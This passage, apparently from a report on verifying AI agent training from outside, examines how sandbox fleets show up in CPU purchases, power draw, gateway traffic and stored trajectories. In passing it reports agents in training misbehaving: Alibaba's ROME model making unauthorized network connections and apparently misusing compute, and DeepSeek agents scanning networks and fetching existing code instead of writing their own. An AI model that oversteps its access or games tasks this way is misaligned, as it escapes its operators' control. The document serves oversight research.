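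Low processor use is probably harder to remove, because the sandbox has to wait while the model generates text. But a fleet can look busy for reasons unrelated to the agents' work. Tan and colleagues traced unusually high processor use on one of Tencent's clusters to a terminal program in each agent's container. An incompatibility with gVisor, the isolation software on the cluster, had caught the program in an endless loop that kept nearly a whole core busy in each container. After a fix, the program's processor use fell to zero. A rule that flagged only idle sandboxes would have missed this cluster.

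The repeated phases should survive most software changes, though their proportions vary. Setup can take up a large part of a run or almost none of it. *NitroBox*, a paper on faster sandboxes for reinforcement learning, reports that replacing Docker, a common container system, cut one training run from 40.6 hours to 28.4. In the Huawei measurements, sandbox setup took only 2.3% of the average attempt. A detector that relied on long setup phases would lose its signal as operators made setup faster.

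The middle phase can also change during a run as the model changes. Over one of the Huawei runs, the average number of turns per rollout rose from 47 to 83 as the model learned to read more files before editing and to check its edits afterwards. Each sandbox would have received more commands and, if nothing else sped up, stayed alive longer.

Some test activity happens before training begins. Amazon checks each task in advance by running its tests on a known correct fix, which must pass, and on an empty fix, which must fail. This check rejected two tasks from a standard benchmark because their tests passed on the empty fix. The checks run in sandboxes while no model is generating anything, so sandbox activity can precede the GPU work it prepares for.

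Some of the activity can happen outside the operator's own building. When DeepSeek's machines are more than 80% busy, DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. In one unit, 200 of these machines absorb about 30% of the overflow at peak times. Sandboxes that start during the largest bursts are therefore the most likely to run elsewhere.

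## Processor counts, purchases and power as outside evidence

Amazon and DeepSeek can count their sandboxes because the sandboxes run on software they control. A verifier without access to the site would have to infer the number of sandboxes from the processors an operator buys, the CPU servers it installs or the electricity it uses. Executives at processor companies have said for much of 2026 that AI agents need far more CPUs than earlier AI systems did, which is an initial reason to think this could work.

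### The claim that agents need more processors

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on an April earnings call that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs had risen from 1:8 to 1:4 and was moving "towards parity or even better", according to *All Eyes on CPU* (2026) by the market research firm TrendForce. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) describes a similar shift and puts the additional CPUs in separate racks beside the GPU racks. NVIDIA, whose main business is GPUs, markets its Vera CPU for agents' sandboxes and reinforcement learning. It began selling Vera as a standalone product in March, and TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Oracle among the early partners.

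The chip designer Arm expects data centers to go from 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt to 120 million. If Arm is right, outsiders should notice the increase easily. The chip with the most cores in TrendForce's survey has 288 and draws about 450 watts. Even with that chip, 120 million cores would use nearly 190 megawatts, almost a fifth of the gigawatt.

All of these companies sell processors or processor designs. *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a estimate from analysts at Bank of America, which doesn't sell either. They expect one CPU for every four GPUs in training, one for every two in inference, and eventually one for every GPU for agents. But this is also a forecast, and it comes with advice to buy AMD and NVIDIA shares.

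Nobody seems to have published an independent processor count across many data centers. Counts for single systems vary widely. *ARL-Tangram* (2026), a paper on resource allocation in agent training, describes a test cluster with 40 GPUs and 15 CPU servers of 256 cores each, or 96 cores per GPU. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scheduler for agent applications that another team evaluated on production infrastructure with nearly a million cores and 1,000 GPUs.

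Processor counts show what an operator owns, which can be far more than a training run needs. ARL-Tangram allocated half a core to each coding rollout, so its 3,840 cores had room for 7,680 rollouts, or 192 per GPU. Amazon's production runs averaged three or four rollouts per GPU.

The number of cores per CPU also matters. Vera has 88, less than a third as many as the 288-core chip. Server design affects the CPU-to-GPU ratio too, because every GPU server needs CPUs to manage its GPUs and feed them data. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) lists several server designs, including one that pairs a single Vera CPU with two of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. A site full of these servers would have a ratio of 1:2 even if it ran no sandboxes.

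Intel associates the highest ratios of CPUs to GPUs with using agents and the lowest with training. On the April call, its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, gave seven or eight GPUs per CPU for training and three or four for inference, and said that agent workloads could need more CPUs than GPUs. His training figure probably describes conventional training, which has no sandboxes. Still, a verifier who found an unusually CPU-heavy site would have at least as much reason to suspect that the operator was serving agents to customers as that it was training them.

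### The sandboxes' share of the bill

For three of their four groups of training runs, Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. They used Amazon's public prices of about $161 an hour for a server with eight B200 GPUs and $4.75 an hour for a CPU server with 96 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory.

A standard sandbox reserves two virtual processors, or 1/48 of the CPU server, at about 10 cents an hour. At 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, the sandboxes cost 33 to 37 cents for every $20 of GPU time, or a little under 2%. But the sandbox also reserves 1/24 of the server's memory, so dividing the server's price by memory doubles the result. Allowing for evaluations and repeated test runs raises the top of the range to 4.0%. These estimates use list prices, and a large customer's real costs could differ.

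*VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another agent training system, reports that sandboxes made up more than 60% of non-GPU costs over three months of production. This is compatible with Amazon's figure, since GPUs are so expensive that most of the other costs can still be a small part of the total. Utilization was low here too, with sandboxes using only about 8% of a machine's memory on average.

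Prices also explain much of the gap between Amazon's few percent and the industry's talk of parity. At Amazon's list prices, renting a whole 96-processor server for every GPU would add only about 24% to the GPU bill. The ratio of CPUs to GPUs can therefore rise a lot while CPU spending stays modest.

The two figures also cover different work. Amazon's estimate includes only the sandboxes used in training runs, while the vendors count everything CPUs do in an AI data center. The CPU tasks AMD lists are coordinating agents' work, carrying out their tool calls and checking each action against security rules, all of which continue as long as customers use the agents.

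### One training run in chips and watts

Some of Yan and colleagues' experiments used 16 GPUs with 128 rollouts in progress. At two virtual processors per rollout, such a run requests 256 virtual processors, or 16 per GPU. If its sandboxes use 10.5% of what they request, as in Amazon's sample of 198, fewer than two of those 16 are busy on average. This estimate leaves out the separate grading sandboxes but is otherwise on the high side, because the run has about twice as many rollouts per GPU as Amazon's production runs.

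A virtual processor usually corresponds to one thread, and many server cores run two threads at once. Sixteen threads per GPU would require one 96-thread CPU for every six GPUs. If a site started with one CPU for every eight GPUs and did only this kind of training, the sandboxes would raise its CPU-to-GPU ratio to about 1:3.4. At the production average, the ratio would be about 1:5. Agent training could produce a shift about as large as the one Tan described, but the site would still be far from having one CPU per GPU. An operator that ran about 13 sandboxes per core, as DeepSeek does at its peak, would need less than one core per GPU and would barely change the ratio.

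The power estimate uses measurements from a server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The server has two Intel Xeon CPUs, each with 96 threads and a maximum rating of 330 watts, and two NVIDIA GPUs that can draw up to 600 watts each. The CPU rating works out to 3.4 watts per thread. While a model worked on software bugs, the two CPUs together drew 333 watts, about half their rating, or 1.7 watts per thread. Applying these figures to the 16-GPU run gives the following range.

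| Assumption | CPU watts per GPU | Share of a 600-watt GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Only the busy threads use power, at the full rating | 6 | 1% |
| All 16 requested threads use the measured average | 28 | 5% |
| All 16 requested threads use the full rating | 55 | 9% |
| Sandboxes fill dedicated servers, 21 to a server, at the measured average | 63 | 11% |

The first row is too low because CPUs use considerable power even when idle. The last row applies if the operator reserves entire servers for sandboxes and memory limits how many fit, as at Amazon. Holding data in memory takes little power by comparison, since the 256 gigabytes in Luo and colleagues' server drew only 14 watts. A reasonable single guess for this run is about 5%, though it would be 2% or 3% at the production average.

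The share is smaller still at the building's power meter, which also records the rest of the GPU servers, the network equipment and the cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center's peak power is about 2.44 times that of its GPUs. A 600-watt GPU therefore corresponds to about 1,460 watts at the meter, and 28 watts of CPU power corresponds to about 45 watts, or 3% of that total. Epoch AI estimated the overhead for cooling and electrical losses by averaging two published multipliers, 1.35 and 1.44, which differ by nearly 7%. An outsider's uncertainty about this overhead alone could therefore hide the whole fleet's 3% share. Kimpson and colleagues track a much larger signal, the rhythmic swing of about 30% in GPU power during training.

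CPU power may not rise noticeably when an agent is working. Luo and colleagues found that the CPUs drew 333 watts while an agent fixed bugs and about 340 watts while the server answered ordinary prompts without tools. The whole server drew 1,406 watts during bug fixing and 1,375 watts when answering ordinary prompts at full load. Luo and colleagues attribute the CPUs' steady draw to the agent's commands and tests, but the figures for ordinary prompts suggest that the software serving the model keeps the CPUs busy anyway. The study ran only one agent at a time, and a machine running many sandboxes would probably draw more power.

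Even a whole DSec unit would need little power and few racks. At the Xeon's rating of 6.9 watts per core, the 30,000 cores that Huang and colleagues report would draw about 0.2 megawatts at full load, about as much as 340 of the 600-watt GPUs. Two of the Vera racks that TrendForce describes, with 256 CPUs each, would provide enough cores and memory for the unit.

The share could grow with newer hardware. Wong and Patel note that AI accelerators are gaining performance per watt much faster than CPUs. A faster GPU finishes the model's turns sooner and can keep more rollouts running, each of which needs a sandbox. Unless operators pack sandboxes more densely, each new GPU generation will need more CPU power beside it.

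### Fairwater's CPU building

Some data centers have CPU installations large enough to see. At Fairwater, a Microsoft data center project that serves OpenAI, Wong and Patel describe a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage next to a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a ratio of about 1:6. This ratio is higher than any share in the table, and the building may be the best evidence that AI sites now need CPUs on an industrial scale.

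The 48-megawatt building is poor evidence of agent training, though. Part of its power goes to storage, and Wong and Patel say it is needed to store and process the petabytes of data that the GPUs generate. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the network that connects the Fairwater sites has millions of CPU cores, which support OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI researchers, its Copilot products and other work. The CPUs in one of DeepSeek's DSec units would use less than half a percent of the building's 48 megawatts.

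Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements to date the construction of individual buildings and estimate that the site's computing equipment uses 369 megawatts. It doesn't divide this figure between GPUs and CPUs. Even with that split, an outsider would still need to know which programs the CPUs were running to tell whether they were being used to train agents.

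### What purchases reveal

Agent training affects the processor market. In February, Wong and Patel reported that leading AI developers were running out of CPUs for reinforcement learning and were competing with cloud providers for ordinary servers. TrendForce reports that Intel and AMD raised some prices late in the first quarter. A verifier might hope to use sales records to find the CPUs used for agent training.

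But the developers were competing for the same servers that run websites and databases. Even TSMC, which makes chips for many of the companies involved, can't tell whether a CPU will go into a personal computer or an AI data center, so it leaves CPUs out of its AI revenue, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April, according to TrendForce. A DSec unit also has only about 160 machines, while Intel alone shipped more than 100 million server CPUs in the five years before ChatGPT appeared.

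Operators buy CPUs for many reasons besides running training sandboxes. Bank of America's analysts expect the server CPU market to exceed $210 billion in 2030, with about $90 billion for CPUs that manage GPUs, another $90 billion for separate agent servers and $30 billion for traditional uses. The agent servers would include sandbox fleets, but also the machines that run customers' agents. Some purchases only replace old equipment. Wong and Patel report that operators are retiring millions of older Intel servers and that one new server can do the work of ten or more. A developer could presumably run sandboxes on the retired machines without buying anything.

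A developer can also rent its CPUs, as DeepSeek does at peak times. In April, Tom's Hardware reported that Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use tens of millions of CPU cores in Amazon's data centers, according to the news aggregator gentic.news. Inspecting Meta's own sites would not reveal those cores. The report linked the deal to running agents and did not mention training them.

Purchase records could be more useful as evidence about a particular company. An order for several racks of CPUs from a developer that sells no agents and runs no cloud service would be a reason to ask questions, and possibly to request an inspection. But most companies that train agents at scale also sell them, so they would have an ordinary explanation for the same order.

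## Network traffic around the sandboxes

Network traffic is more direct evidence of how CPUs are being used than an order for CPUs, which gives little indication of their purpose. The model's commands and their results usually have to cross the network between the GPU servers and the sandboxes.

### What travels to and from a sandbox

Commands and results are mostly short pieces of text. Requests to create, pause and delete sandboxes take the same route.

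Image data travels from storage servers to the host machines. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's hosts fetch each part of an image from a shared file system when a program first reads it, rather than copying the whole image before starting a sandbox. In their samples, this came to between about 0.4 and 1.1 gigabytes per image, depending on the programming language. The sandbox's writes stay on the host's local disk, so image data moves almost entirely in one direction. DeepSeek also uses this file system for its training jobs, but training data presumably goes to GPU servers, so the two kinds of traffic should be distinguishable by destination.

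Sandboxes also send requests. If a program needs a library that the sandbox's image lacks, the sandbox can download it from the internet or from a package mirror, which is a local copy of a public software repository. DeepSeek gives each sandbox a list of permitted addresses, ports and protocols, and can change the list between stages of a task. Amazon's sandboxes for software tasks block all outgoing traffic except replies. Blocking can change test results, which gives operators a reason to leave some connections open. When Yan and colleagues tested 500 known correct fixes from a standard benchmark, 11 received a different verdict with outgoing traffic blocked.

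Updated weights travel only between GPU servers, so they don't pass through the sandboxes.

### DeepSeek's gateway

DeepSeek trusts its GPU servers but not its sandboxes, because sandboxes run model-written code and some can reach outside networks. It therefore isolates the two from each other, except for a single gateway service called the apiserver. Every request to create a sandbox, run a command or stream output passes through this gateway.

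The gateway is a natural place to observe this traffic, because a recorder there could cover a whole DSec unit without touching the GPUs or the 160 host machines. Even without reading any contents, it could log each message's time, size and direction. The operator could learn more from DSec's permission checks and from each sandbox's ID, which encodes the machine that hosts it. DeepSeek also has its own reason to keep the gateway, which protects the GPU servers from the model's code.

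The gateway is a single path, but it runs on multiple machines. Any instance of the apiserver can handle any request, so DeepSeek can add instances as traffic grows. The instances share one network address, and switches distribute requests among them. A recorder at one instance would miss most of the traffic, so a verifier would have to record at every instance or at the switches in front of them.

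In Amazon's Sandman, programs in the training job connect directly to each sandbox's address. An earlier version had an extra routing layer, and without it the median time from requesting a waiting sandbox to running its first command fell from 2.3 seconds to 0.05 seconds. Requests to create sandboxes still go through the cluster's shared Kubernetes control service, so a verifier could count sandboxes there. Recording the commands would require monitoring the network between the training job and as many as 378 host machines. The sandboxes keep no log of past requests, so a verifier couldn't use them to recover missed commands.

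A developer that rents sandboxes sends its requests through the provider's gateway. Before building Sandman, Amazon's team used a service hosted by Amazon's own cloud business, which by default limited each account to 30 calls a second for starting, stopping or using sessions. When many rollouts ended together, requests to stop sessions reached about 117 a second, including retries. The provider could notice such a burst without access to the developer's site.

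Even a complete recording at DeepSeek's gateway would contain no weight updates, so it might not distinguish training from evaluation.

The traffic at the gateway also depends on where the agent's control loop runs. DeepSeek now runs the loop on the sandbox platform, so commands can stay there, but text going to and from the model has to pass through the gateway. A detector fitted to short commands would probably need refitting after such a change. Huang and colleagues don't describe the format of the exchange with the model.

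### The volume of command traffic

If a sandbox receives 100 commands and each uses 10 kilobytes of traffic, including its result and transmission overhead, the total is 1 megabyte per sandbox. Both assumptions are probably high. The Huawei runs averaged 47 to 83 turns per rollout, and Amazon usually limited the text after the prompt to 16,384 tokens (words or fragments of words), or about 65 kilobytes at four bytes per token. However, the network can carry more data than the model reads. Amazon's editing tool, for example, fetches a whole file before changing it, even when the model gets a shortened view.

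For one DSec unit, which creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, the average traffic would be

3,000,000 × 1 megabyte ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 35 megabytes per second,

or about 0.3 gigabits per second. At the peak there are 380,000 live sandboxes. If each spreads its megabyte over the median container lifetime of 1,044 seconds, the total is 2.9 gigabits per second. Each of DeepSeek's storage servers has two network links of 400 gigabits per second, and the commands of the entire unit would take up 0.7% of one link.

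The volume is much larger if the control loop runs beside the sandbox and sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, as agent software often does. The first step then sends 10 kilobytes, the second 20, and so on, for a total of

10 kilobytes × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 50 megabytes.

Measurements of real agents are of the same order of magnitude. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic of 3,114 agent runs. The 516 runs closest to software engineering averaged 65 megabytes each, including traffic to and from the model and any downloads.

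| Traffic per sandbox | Daily average, gigabits per second | At 380,000 live sandboxes, gigabits per second | Share of one 400-gigabit link at that peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte (commands and results) | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| 50 megabytes (conversation resent at every step) | 14 | 146 | 36% |
| 65 megabytes (coding runs in ANT) | 18 | 189 | 47% |

The traffic in all three cases fits within a single link. Image data would take more bandwidth. At 0.4 gigabytes per sandbox, it would average about 110 gigabits per second over a day if the hosts reused nothing, though in practice they share cached files. Copying Prime Intellect's 212-gigabyte model once would move as much data as the command traffic of 212,000 sandboxes in the first case.

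A verifier who measured only bytes could therefore miss a large fleet's commands. The number of messages is more distinctive. With 100 commands per sandbox, the fleet would run about 36,000 commands a second at its peak, and a few training programs would hold connections to hundreds of thousands of sandboxes.

Timing should also help identify training. Each rollout alternates short exchanges with pauses, and rollouts start in groups. One of Amazon's runs started 64 rollouts within a second. In the same group of runs, about 80% of requests for the same image came less than ten seconds apart. When DeepSeek pauses the sandboxes of an interrupted GPU job, the pause requests should appear at the gateway as a burst of similar messages followed by silence.

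Which side opens the connection is informative when the control loop runs beside the GPUs. At Amazon, the training job opens the connections, and a sandbox with both of Sandman's network restrictions accepts commands only from the training job and its own host machine. But in the Huawei framework, the sandbox contacts the model, so a rule based on which side opens the connection would fail.

These expected patterns come from descriptions of the systems. Neither DeepSeek nor Amazon has published a recording of the traffic, so it is unclear how well the patterns would stand out from other traffic on a real network.

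### Recognizing agents in encrypted traffic

A verifier may have only the size, timing and direction of packets, because the traffic is encrypted or the operator won't share its contents. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how much of an agent's activity can be inferred from this metadata. All of them studied agents in use rather than in training.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) considers an eavesdropper between a user and an online agent. Its method, AgentPrint, has each agent write sample queries that match its advertised abilities, such as summarizing videos or generating websites. It runs these queries to elicit the agent's characteristic behavior, then trains a classifier to recognize the agent from the resulting traffic, divided into short time slices.

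*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, reports an F1 score of 0.866 for AgentPrint. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and has a maximum of 1. The study also cites a benchmark that identified the underlying language model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, meaning accuracy averaged over the models, and Whisper Leak, which infers the topic of a user's prompt across 28 models.

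According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, this approach requires recording traffic on the network path and fitting a classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability and doesn't identify a process or user. A gateway like DeepSeek's would solve the recording problem. Fitting the classifier could be harder than in these studies, because a developer's internal agent software may not be public. The verifier would then need the operator's help to make reference recordings. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* runs on an employee's computer and avoids traffic analysis, but it can't detect agents inside virtual machines or containers.

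ANT is the most detailed study of what can and can't be inferred from network traffic. Li and colleagues ran agents on 20 kinds of tasks in five scenarios, including question answering, coding and cyberattacks, and recorded each run separately. They then tested 13 existing classifiers using only packet headers and features such as size and timing, with network addresses hidden.

The best classifier identified the scenario 72.7% of the time and the worst 43.1%. The eight classifiers tested on individual actions, such as searching the web or creating code, chose the correct group out of 47 only 36% to 46% of the time. They did much better on common actions than on rare ones.

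All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious from harmless runs, but the test set had 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so labeling every run harmless would also have been 90% accurate. Seven of the 13 found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four detected nearly all attacks on websites but no attempts to write malicious code or escape a sandbox. Attacking a website creates unusual traffic, whereas writing malicious code creates much the same traffic as ordinary coding.

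Training and evaluation are also hard to tell apart, since the agent may run the same commands in both. ANT gives little reason to expect that a classifier could separate them using command traffic alone.

Li and colleagues also found that the agent's exchanges with the model were the most useful part of the traffic for identifying the scenario. Using only those exchanges raised the average accuracy of eight classifiers by 5.6 percentage points, while removing them lowered it by 4.3 points. At Amazon and in DeepSeek's older design, the control loop contacts the model without going through the sandboxes, so an observer at a gateway between the GPU servers and the sandboxes would get only the less informative traffic. Moving the loop to the sandbox platform could make the model exchanges observable.

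A training fleet may still be easier to recognize than one agent's task, since thousands of sessions start together and repeat the same pattern. Testing this would require traffic recordings from a real training run, an evaluation and a customer-facing service, ideally at the same site.

### Outbound traffic as evidence

Most of the traffic described so far stays inside the operator's network, unless the operator rents sandboxes elsewhere. An outside party has the best chance of noticing outbound connections.

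Alibaba's report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes unexpected behavior that researchers discovered while developing ROME, an agent model trained on more than a million trajectories. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that suggested unauthorized use of computing power.

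The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with rollouts in which the model was using tools and running code. None of the tasks called for this traffic.

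The first evidence therefore came from a general security product, not a tool for monitoring AI. A third party running such a firewall could receive the same alerts. But the alerts alone could also have come from a hacked server, and the team needed its own training records to connect them to an agent. The alerts also depended on the model misbehaving, so an agent that kept to its tasks would have triggered none, however much training the servers were doing.

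Some outbound traffic would look ordinary even when an agent is misusing its network access. DeepSeek's agents used package download services to look for existing implementations of code they were supposed to write themselves. They also scanned the network for mirrors they could reach. The operator of a public package library might notice thousands of sandboxes requesting the same files. But if the developer runs its own mirror, as DeepSeek does, the operator would probably see only the mirror's requests.

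OpenAI has removed this source of evidence for its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluation. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the models now use a stored copy of the web. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited current limits in alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure.

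OpenAI restated the policy in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

If this isolation works, nobody outside OpenAI can detect a training run from the sandboxes' internet traffic, because requests for web pages would go to the stored copy on an internal network. The operator should be able to spot violations more easily, because any attempt to reach the internet would clearly be one, instead of blending in with many other connections. The developers most likely to set off an outsider's firewall alert would be those with the weakest containment.

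A verifier would also need to check that an "offline" run really is offline. Amazon's team tested six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access, and all six reached the internet. The label alone did nothing, because only a modified version of the software that creates sandboxes installed the block on outbound traffic. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the block.

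## What agent training leaves in storage

Cutting a training run off from the internet doesn't remove its need for storage. An operator that trains agents typically writes some or all of the following to disk:

- Environment images, so that thousands of sandboxes can start from the same files without reinstalling software.
- Snapshots of sandboxes, so that a paused rollout can continue later or new sandboxes can start from a saved state.
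- Command logs, which list what the agents ran and what came back.
- Trajectories and their scores, from which the learner computes its updates.
- Model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. They protect a run against crashes and give the operator versions to evaluate.

### Environment images

DeepSeek builds a sandbox's file system from separate layers. A base image contains the operating system and general software such as Python, a workspace contains one task's code and the libraries it needs, and toolkits contain the agent software, which changes often. This lets DeepSeek update a toolkit without rebuilding every workspace. Huang and colleagues counted the layers in use during one week in early 2026.

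| | Containers | MicroVMs |
|---|---|---|
| Base images | 11,266 | 2 |
| Workspaces | 102,171 | 53,590 |
| Snapshots | none listed | 4,889 |
| Total size | 82.8 terabytes | 50.9 terabytes |

The whole store is larger still, at several petabytes, but the number of workspaces is probably more informative than the number of bytes. Evaluations reuse fixed sets of tasks so that results stay comparable, and SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, has only 500. Training benefits from variety, and Prime Intellect's image store held more than 20,000 images with GitHub projects already installed, according to Senghaas and colleagues. More than 150,000 active workspaces in a week are hard to explain by evaluation alone. But images are better evidence of preparation than of training, because they exist before a run starts and can remain long after it ends.

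Snapshots can also come from building new environments before training. DeepSeek has agents do this in the same kind of sandboxes it uses for training. An agent can save its changes to disk at any point, and DSec can then start new sandboxes from the saved state.

In DeepSeek's records, the median container image served three sandboxes within a single job, and the median microVM image served one. A verifier might expect groups of 8 or 16 sandboxes to start from the same image, because the learner commonly compares that many attempts. Evaluation and environment building may have lowered the medians, or DeepSeek may use smaller groups.

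### Why little of an image crosses the network

DeepSeek's hosts load image data on demand. In the images that Huang and colleagues sampled, programs read between 4.2% of the data (JavaScript projects) and 13.3% (Go projects). A monitor measuring traffic between storage and hosts would therefore record roughly a tenth as much as with full downloads, and less when a host already has some of the data. Du and colleagues found a similar reduction at Huawei, where starting sandboxes from 100 images generated 21.6 gigabytes of network traffic with full downloads and 1.59 gigabytes with on-demand loading.

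Operators load container images on demand for speed. When Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten test machines, the job took about 35 minutes with on-demand loading and more than an hour with full downloads. On-demand loading also cut the data written to each machine's disks from more than 1,600 gigabytes to about 700. Each machine still wrote about 600 gigabytes when it already had every image, so most of the remaining writes probably came from the agents' own work. That is around 0.7 gigabytes per sandbox, and most of it presumably disappears when DSec deletes the sandbox.

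On-demand loading reduces traffic but can make the records more detailed. The requests reveal which parts of an image a program opened and when, while a full download reveals only that a host requested the image. DeepSeek calculated from its file-access traces that 30 terabytes of image data would cover everything that 70% of its container tasks read, and it copied that data to the cloud storage that serves its rented machines. A cloud provider can therefore end up storing a large share of a developer's training environments.

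### Command logs

DeepSeek once reconstructed interrupted rollouts from a log of each finished command's result. Reusing these results avoided the errors that can come from running a command twice, such as adding the same line to a file again. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, recovery no longer needs this log, so a verifier who depended on it would have lost evidence because of an ordinary engineering improvement.

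DSec records command output so that the training software can collect it later. One agent ran a standard Linux program that prints the same line endlessly, and the recorded output grew to tens of gigabytes. Command logs are good evidence that agents were working, but not that a model was being trained.

### The size of the trajectories

Suppose that a site runs 3 million rollouts a day, one for each sandbox that a DSec unit creates. This is an overestimate, since many sandboxes only run tests. In one of the Huawei training runs, the average rollout grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, so 60,000 is a reasonable middle value. A token's ID number takes four bytes, the probability that the model gave it takes another four, and two more leave room for other labels. The daily total is

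3,000,000 rollouts × 60,000 tokens × 10 bytes = 1.8 terabytes.

A week of trajectories would take up about 13 terabytes, a tenth of the 134 terabytes of images and workspaces active at DeepSeek in a week. The gap could be larger or smaller, because the image figures may cover more than one DSec unit.

Some training systems temporarily store far more. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many sub-networks (the experts) and selects a few of them for each token. The learner can select different experts than the generator did for the same token, which distorts the update. Many systems therefore record the generator's selections and repeat them during training. The record for each token takes

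layers × experts selected per layer × bytes per selection.

*EPIC* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, gives the example of a model with 48 such layers that selects eight experts in each. The selections take up 384 bytes per token at one byte each, or 1,536 at four bytes each. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of a larger training system, reports 960 bytes per token, or about 37 gigabytes for a batch of 1,024 rollouts.

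| Data kept for each token | Bytes per token | Per rollout | Per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs only | 4 | 0.24 megabytes | 0.7 terabytes | 5 terabytes |
| IDs, probabilities and labels | 10 | 0.6 megabytes | 1.8 terabytes | 13 terabytes |
| The same, plus expert selections | 970 | 58 megabytes | 175 terabytes | 1,220 terabytes |

With expert selections included, a week of trajectories would be nine times the size of the active images. But the selections are useful only while the learner is training on that batch, so an operator has little reason to keep them. In the long run, trajectories probably take up less storage than images.

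The number of stored records is a poor guide to the number of rollouts. *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training agents with existing agent software, notes that saving each model call separately can produce hundreds of records from one coding problem. If every record repeated the whole conversation so far, a rollout with 80 calls would take up about 40 times as much space as a single copy of the full conversation. The system described in *QwenGyre* (2026) avoids this repetition by storing the shared beginning of such records once.

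### Records that point to training

A company that sells a coding assistant may also log its customers' prompts and the agent's commands and their results, but training requires more exact records. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an agent model, explains that a chat log isn't enough because converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. The system it describes records the exact token IDs, the model version, the rollout and turn that each call belongs to, and a loss mask, which marks the tokens the learner should train on.

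The last column of this table is a judgment about typical services and not a measurement.

| Record | Use in training | Likely in an ordinary service log? |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every attempt | Determines whether the learner makes the attempt's outputs more or less likely | Rarely, apart from user ratings |
| Many attempts at the same task | Provide the average against which the learner compares each score | Rarely |
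| The probability of each token | Shows how far the model has changed since it wrote the token | Rarely |
| A loss mask | Limits the update to tokens that the model wrote | No |
| Expert selections | Let the learner repeat the generator's computation | No |
| The model version | Lets the operator discard stale rollouts | Often, but it would change far less frequently |

Prime Intellect's learner divides the current model's probability for each token by the probability the token had when it was generated, and ignores the token if the result is below 0.5 or above 5. An operator that discarded the original probabilities couldn't apply this check.

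Scores and repeated attempts are limited evidence of training because task selection can produce them too. Before training, Du and colleagues had a different model attempt each of 21,681 tasks four times and kept the 2,699 that it solved one, two or three times. This produced about 87,000 scored attempts, grouped by task, none of them for updating a model. Each training run that followed had fewer attempts, about 65,000.

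A better sign of training is a model version that changes every few minutes or hours across otherwise similar groups of attempts. The best evidence is a learner reading the trajectories back from storage. *KnitTrans* (Xiao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a system tested on 256 GPUs. When a rollout finishes, the system writes the trajectory to distributed storage and sends a short description to a control program. Once the control program accepts enough trajectories for a batch, processes beside the learner's GPUs fetch the parts that each GPU needs. A complete access log would therefore show GPU servers reading accepted trajectories soon after they were written, and no reads of rejected ones.

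Comparing two successive checkpoints could confirm the result by showing whether the weights had changed, which a verifier can't learn by counting transfers between GPU servers. But every kind of training produces checkpoints, so the verifier would still need the trajectories to connect them to agent training. Prime Intellect writes its trajectories and its multi-terabyte checkpoints to the same high-speed storage system.

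These records may not last, and some never reach a disk. *MOLT* (2026) describes a training framework that keeps each trajectory in the memory of the machine that produced it until the learner fetches it. Xiao and colleagues' system can also use memory instead of disks. Researchers sometimes lose trajectories they want, as when Du and colleagues had to fill in the first point of one graph from an earlier run because they hadn't kept the transcripts. An inspector arriving after a run could find images and a final checkpoint with nothing in between. The operator might also be unwilling to share any remaining trajectories, since they reveal its tasks and methods.

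### Training on trajectories later or elsewhere

Agentic reinforcement learning needs fresh trajectories, but a developer can also save trajectories and train on them months later. The developer can even use them to train a different model from the one that produced them.

In a 2025 post, *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, the cloud company Nebius reports that it had a coding model with 480 billion parameters attempt real GitHub issues from 1,823 Python projects, and stored 67,074 trajectories. Nebius then trained two other models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, to imitate only the 32,161 trajectories in which the agent solved the issue. The smaller model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.7% to 50.3%, and the larger one's from 46.2% to 61.7%.

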